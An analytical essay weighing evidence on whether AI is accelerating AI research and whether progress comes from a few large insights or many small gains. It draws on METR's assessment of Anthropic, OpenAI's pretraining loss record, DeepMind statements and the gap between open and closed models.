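Scale can greatly change how much a new design improves efficiency. Suppose a design is twice as efficient as the old one in a small experiment, and its advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in computation. In a training run ten million times as large, it would be 256 times as efficient as the old one. Researchers who tried it only on small models would take it for one useful trick among many.

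This is some of the best evidence for Yudkowsky's view that a few insights matter most, but it depends on a long extrapolation, since nobody has trained an LSTM at the scale of today's largest models. Hanson can also fairly reply that the transformer combined several existing ideas and became so valuable only after companies bought far more computing power. Google did not keep the advantage of its discovery, because it published the transformer and OpenAI released its first transformer language model a year later.

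Small experiments may make progress look more gradual than it is. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers try to train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Within a year, about twenty records cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three, and none cut it by much more than a third. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, says in its *Notes* that it has classified what people and AI agents contributed to the contest. The contest supports the idea that many small gains can add up to a large one. But it can't reveal an insight that matters only at a much larger scale, and its records don't include ideas that failed.

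### More code and faster research

Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. It says Claude can now work out how to solve loosely described engineering problems and match or beat skilled people at running well-specified experiments. By mid-2026, its engineers were producing about eight times as much code as in earlier years.

This doesn't mean that research was eight times as fast. METR's Thomas Kwa estimated the effect in July 2026, though some of his colleagues disagreed with him. Kwa (2026) uses a standard economic model in which a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking and discussing results. If code output rises by a factor of $M$, everything else stays the same, and researchers used to spend a share $\beta$ of their time coding, their output rises by

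$$U = M^{\beta}$$

With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, researchers get 2.83 times as much done. Kwa's rough central estimate is that AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, which would lower the figure to about 2.1. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. In March 2026, METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed a benchmark's tests.

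Research also needs computers for experiments, and Claude's help with coding doesn't add any. Using another researcher's estimate of how much labour and computing each contribute to progress, Kwa calculates that researchers who get 2.83 times as much done would make AI development only 1.77 times as fast.

Anthropic also measured how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In September, Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported a share of 26%. According to IT之家, it had been below 1% in February. The increase is large, but Claude itself investigated how the tasks were done, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation.

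A quarter of the work doesn't necessarily include a quarter of the important ideas. In April 2026, Anthropic said that the acceleration was mostly in engineering, not research judgement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment from that summer that supports this. Researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers, without the papers, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work. The agents could build and run experiments, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and at recognising when an approach had failed. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that earlier attempts to have models train new models had brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps (ABC News, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026).

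Anthropic's account therefore mostly shows AI helping with many ordinary tasks. It includes no example of Claude finding an insight as important as the transformer, although the company would have good commercial reasons not to publish one.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether progress had sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says they interviewed about fifteen employees, reviewed internal data and took no payment. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

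| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |

METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

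Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's private estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher.

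If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that capabilities grow through both better methods and more training compute. Suppose each normally contributes half of the growth. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double total growth. If methods normally contribute two thirds, the figure is 2.5 times.

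Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and the supply of computers for experiments doesn't change, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that methods are arriving two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

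That ratio matters more to the dispute than the doubling itself. If researchers working ten times as fast only double the rate of progress, powerful insights probably can't be found by cleverness alone. But a shortage of computers for testing ideas would have the same effect, so this is only moderate evidence for Hanson's side.

### A jump, a steeper slope, or an old advance arriving late

An index that averages many benchmarks can't distinguish one large insight from hundreds of small ones, but the shape of its growth gives some clues. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new tier of larger models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show one jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay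 (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. If the jump came from making the model larger, it wouldn't be evidence of a new insight.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, makes a better argument against METR's explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in the middle to late part of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. It had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train these to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of the same advance later.

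If so, one important advance explains both accelerations and took about a year to spread from one company to the other. Yudkowsky would then be right about the size of the advance and Hanson about its spread. However, Anthropic released a model with a reasoning mode in February 2025, months before its acceleration, so the explanation works only if Anthropic began using the method on a large scale later. METR also saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not see.

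Reasoning may not have been a single advance either. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning at about the same time. Progress accelerated on three of its four measures, but not on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts at writing a program and no outside tools. The gains were therefore uneven, even though they came from a very general learning method.

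In either case, each company's progress changed pace once in the public data. A strongly recursive loop should make progress speed up repeatedly, as each better model helps to find the next improvement faster. One year of data is too little to tell whether this has started.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI released a different kind of evidence in November 2026. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before any reinforcement learning. The usual measure of success is the loss:

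$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token that came next in a text of $N$ tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. For a loss measured in natural logarithms, these rates mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

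The sudden change on the graph may reflect many small gains applied at once rather than a breakthrough. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of human discoveries at once, and then used computing power it had not been able to use before. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation.

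Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it doesn't measure the reinforcement-learning stage. For example, Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, a gap he attributes largely to reinforcement learning.

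The reverse is also possible, because the general capability indexes show no change of pace to match the recent fall in loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesised in December that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing a longer answer, which the loss doesn't measure. For now, OpenAI's record shows a large change in one measure of one stage of training, but not whether a large insight caused it.

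### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end speed-up of AI research and development, although AI was automating some components with people still involved.

On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The company had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI had helped design architectures, adjust settings, produce training data and find faults.

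These statements can both be true, because AI may help with every part of the work without making the whole process measurably faster, especially if training time or computing power is the bottleneck. A laboratory can also release several versions of a model quickly without improving its best model quickly. The October report is better evidence about speed because Google set out to measure it. Kavukcuoglu's comments are more recent but give no figure for the acceleration. His examples sound like many small gains, but Google has not said how much each contributed.

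### How long a lead lasts

Public models show little sign that any company's lead over its competitors is growing, though it should grow if advances stay with the company that discovers them. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek also described its training method and published the weights, so any competitor could study both.

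R1 is an open-weight model, so anybody can download, run or modify it. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In 2025, using its capabilities index, it estimated an average gap of about three months. This is much closer to Hanson's prediction than to Yudkowsky's. However, the two estimates used different methods, and a developer that trains its model for benchmarks can narrow the gap on them without matching a rival on other work.

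A gap in months can also be misleading when progress speeds up. Suppose a rival is six months behind and both companies double their pace. The rival will now reach the leader's present level in three months, so the gap seems to have halved, but the leader is just as far ahead in capability. If only the leader doubles its pace, a year later it will be 18 months ahead at the rival's rate of progress. The gap therefore depends heavily on whether other companies are speeding up as much as Anthropic. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times, which includes other developers' models, doesn't settle this, because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

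Comparisons of public models also miss what companies keep secret. Anthropic told METR that it aimed to redact information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Evidently Anthropic thinks it knows things its rivals don't, though these could be a few insights or many small details.

Small gains may benefit some laboratories more than others. A 1% saving is worth ten million dollars to a company that spends a billion dollars on a training run, but only ten thousand to one that spends a million. The larger company can afford to look for many more such savings, which usually stay hidden in its own code. If most progress now comes from such gains, a few rich laboratories could pull ahead of the rest without any of them getting far ahead of the other rich ones.
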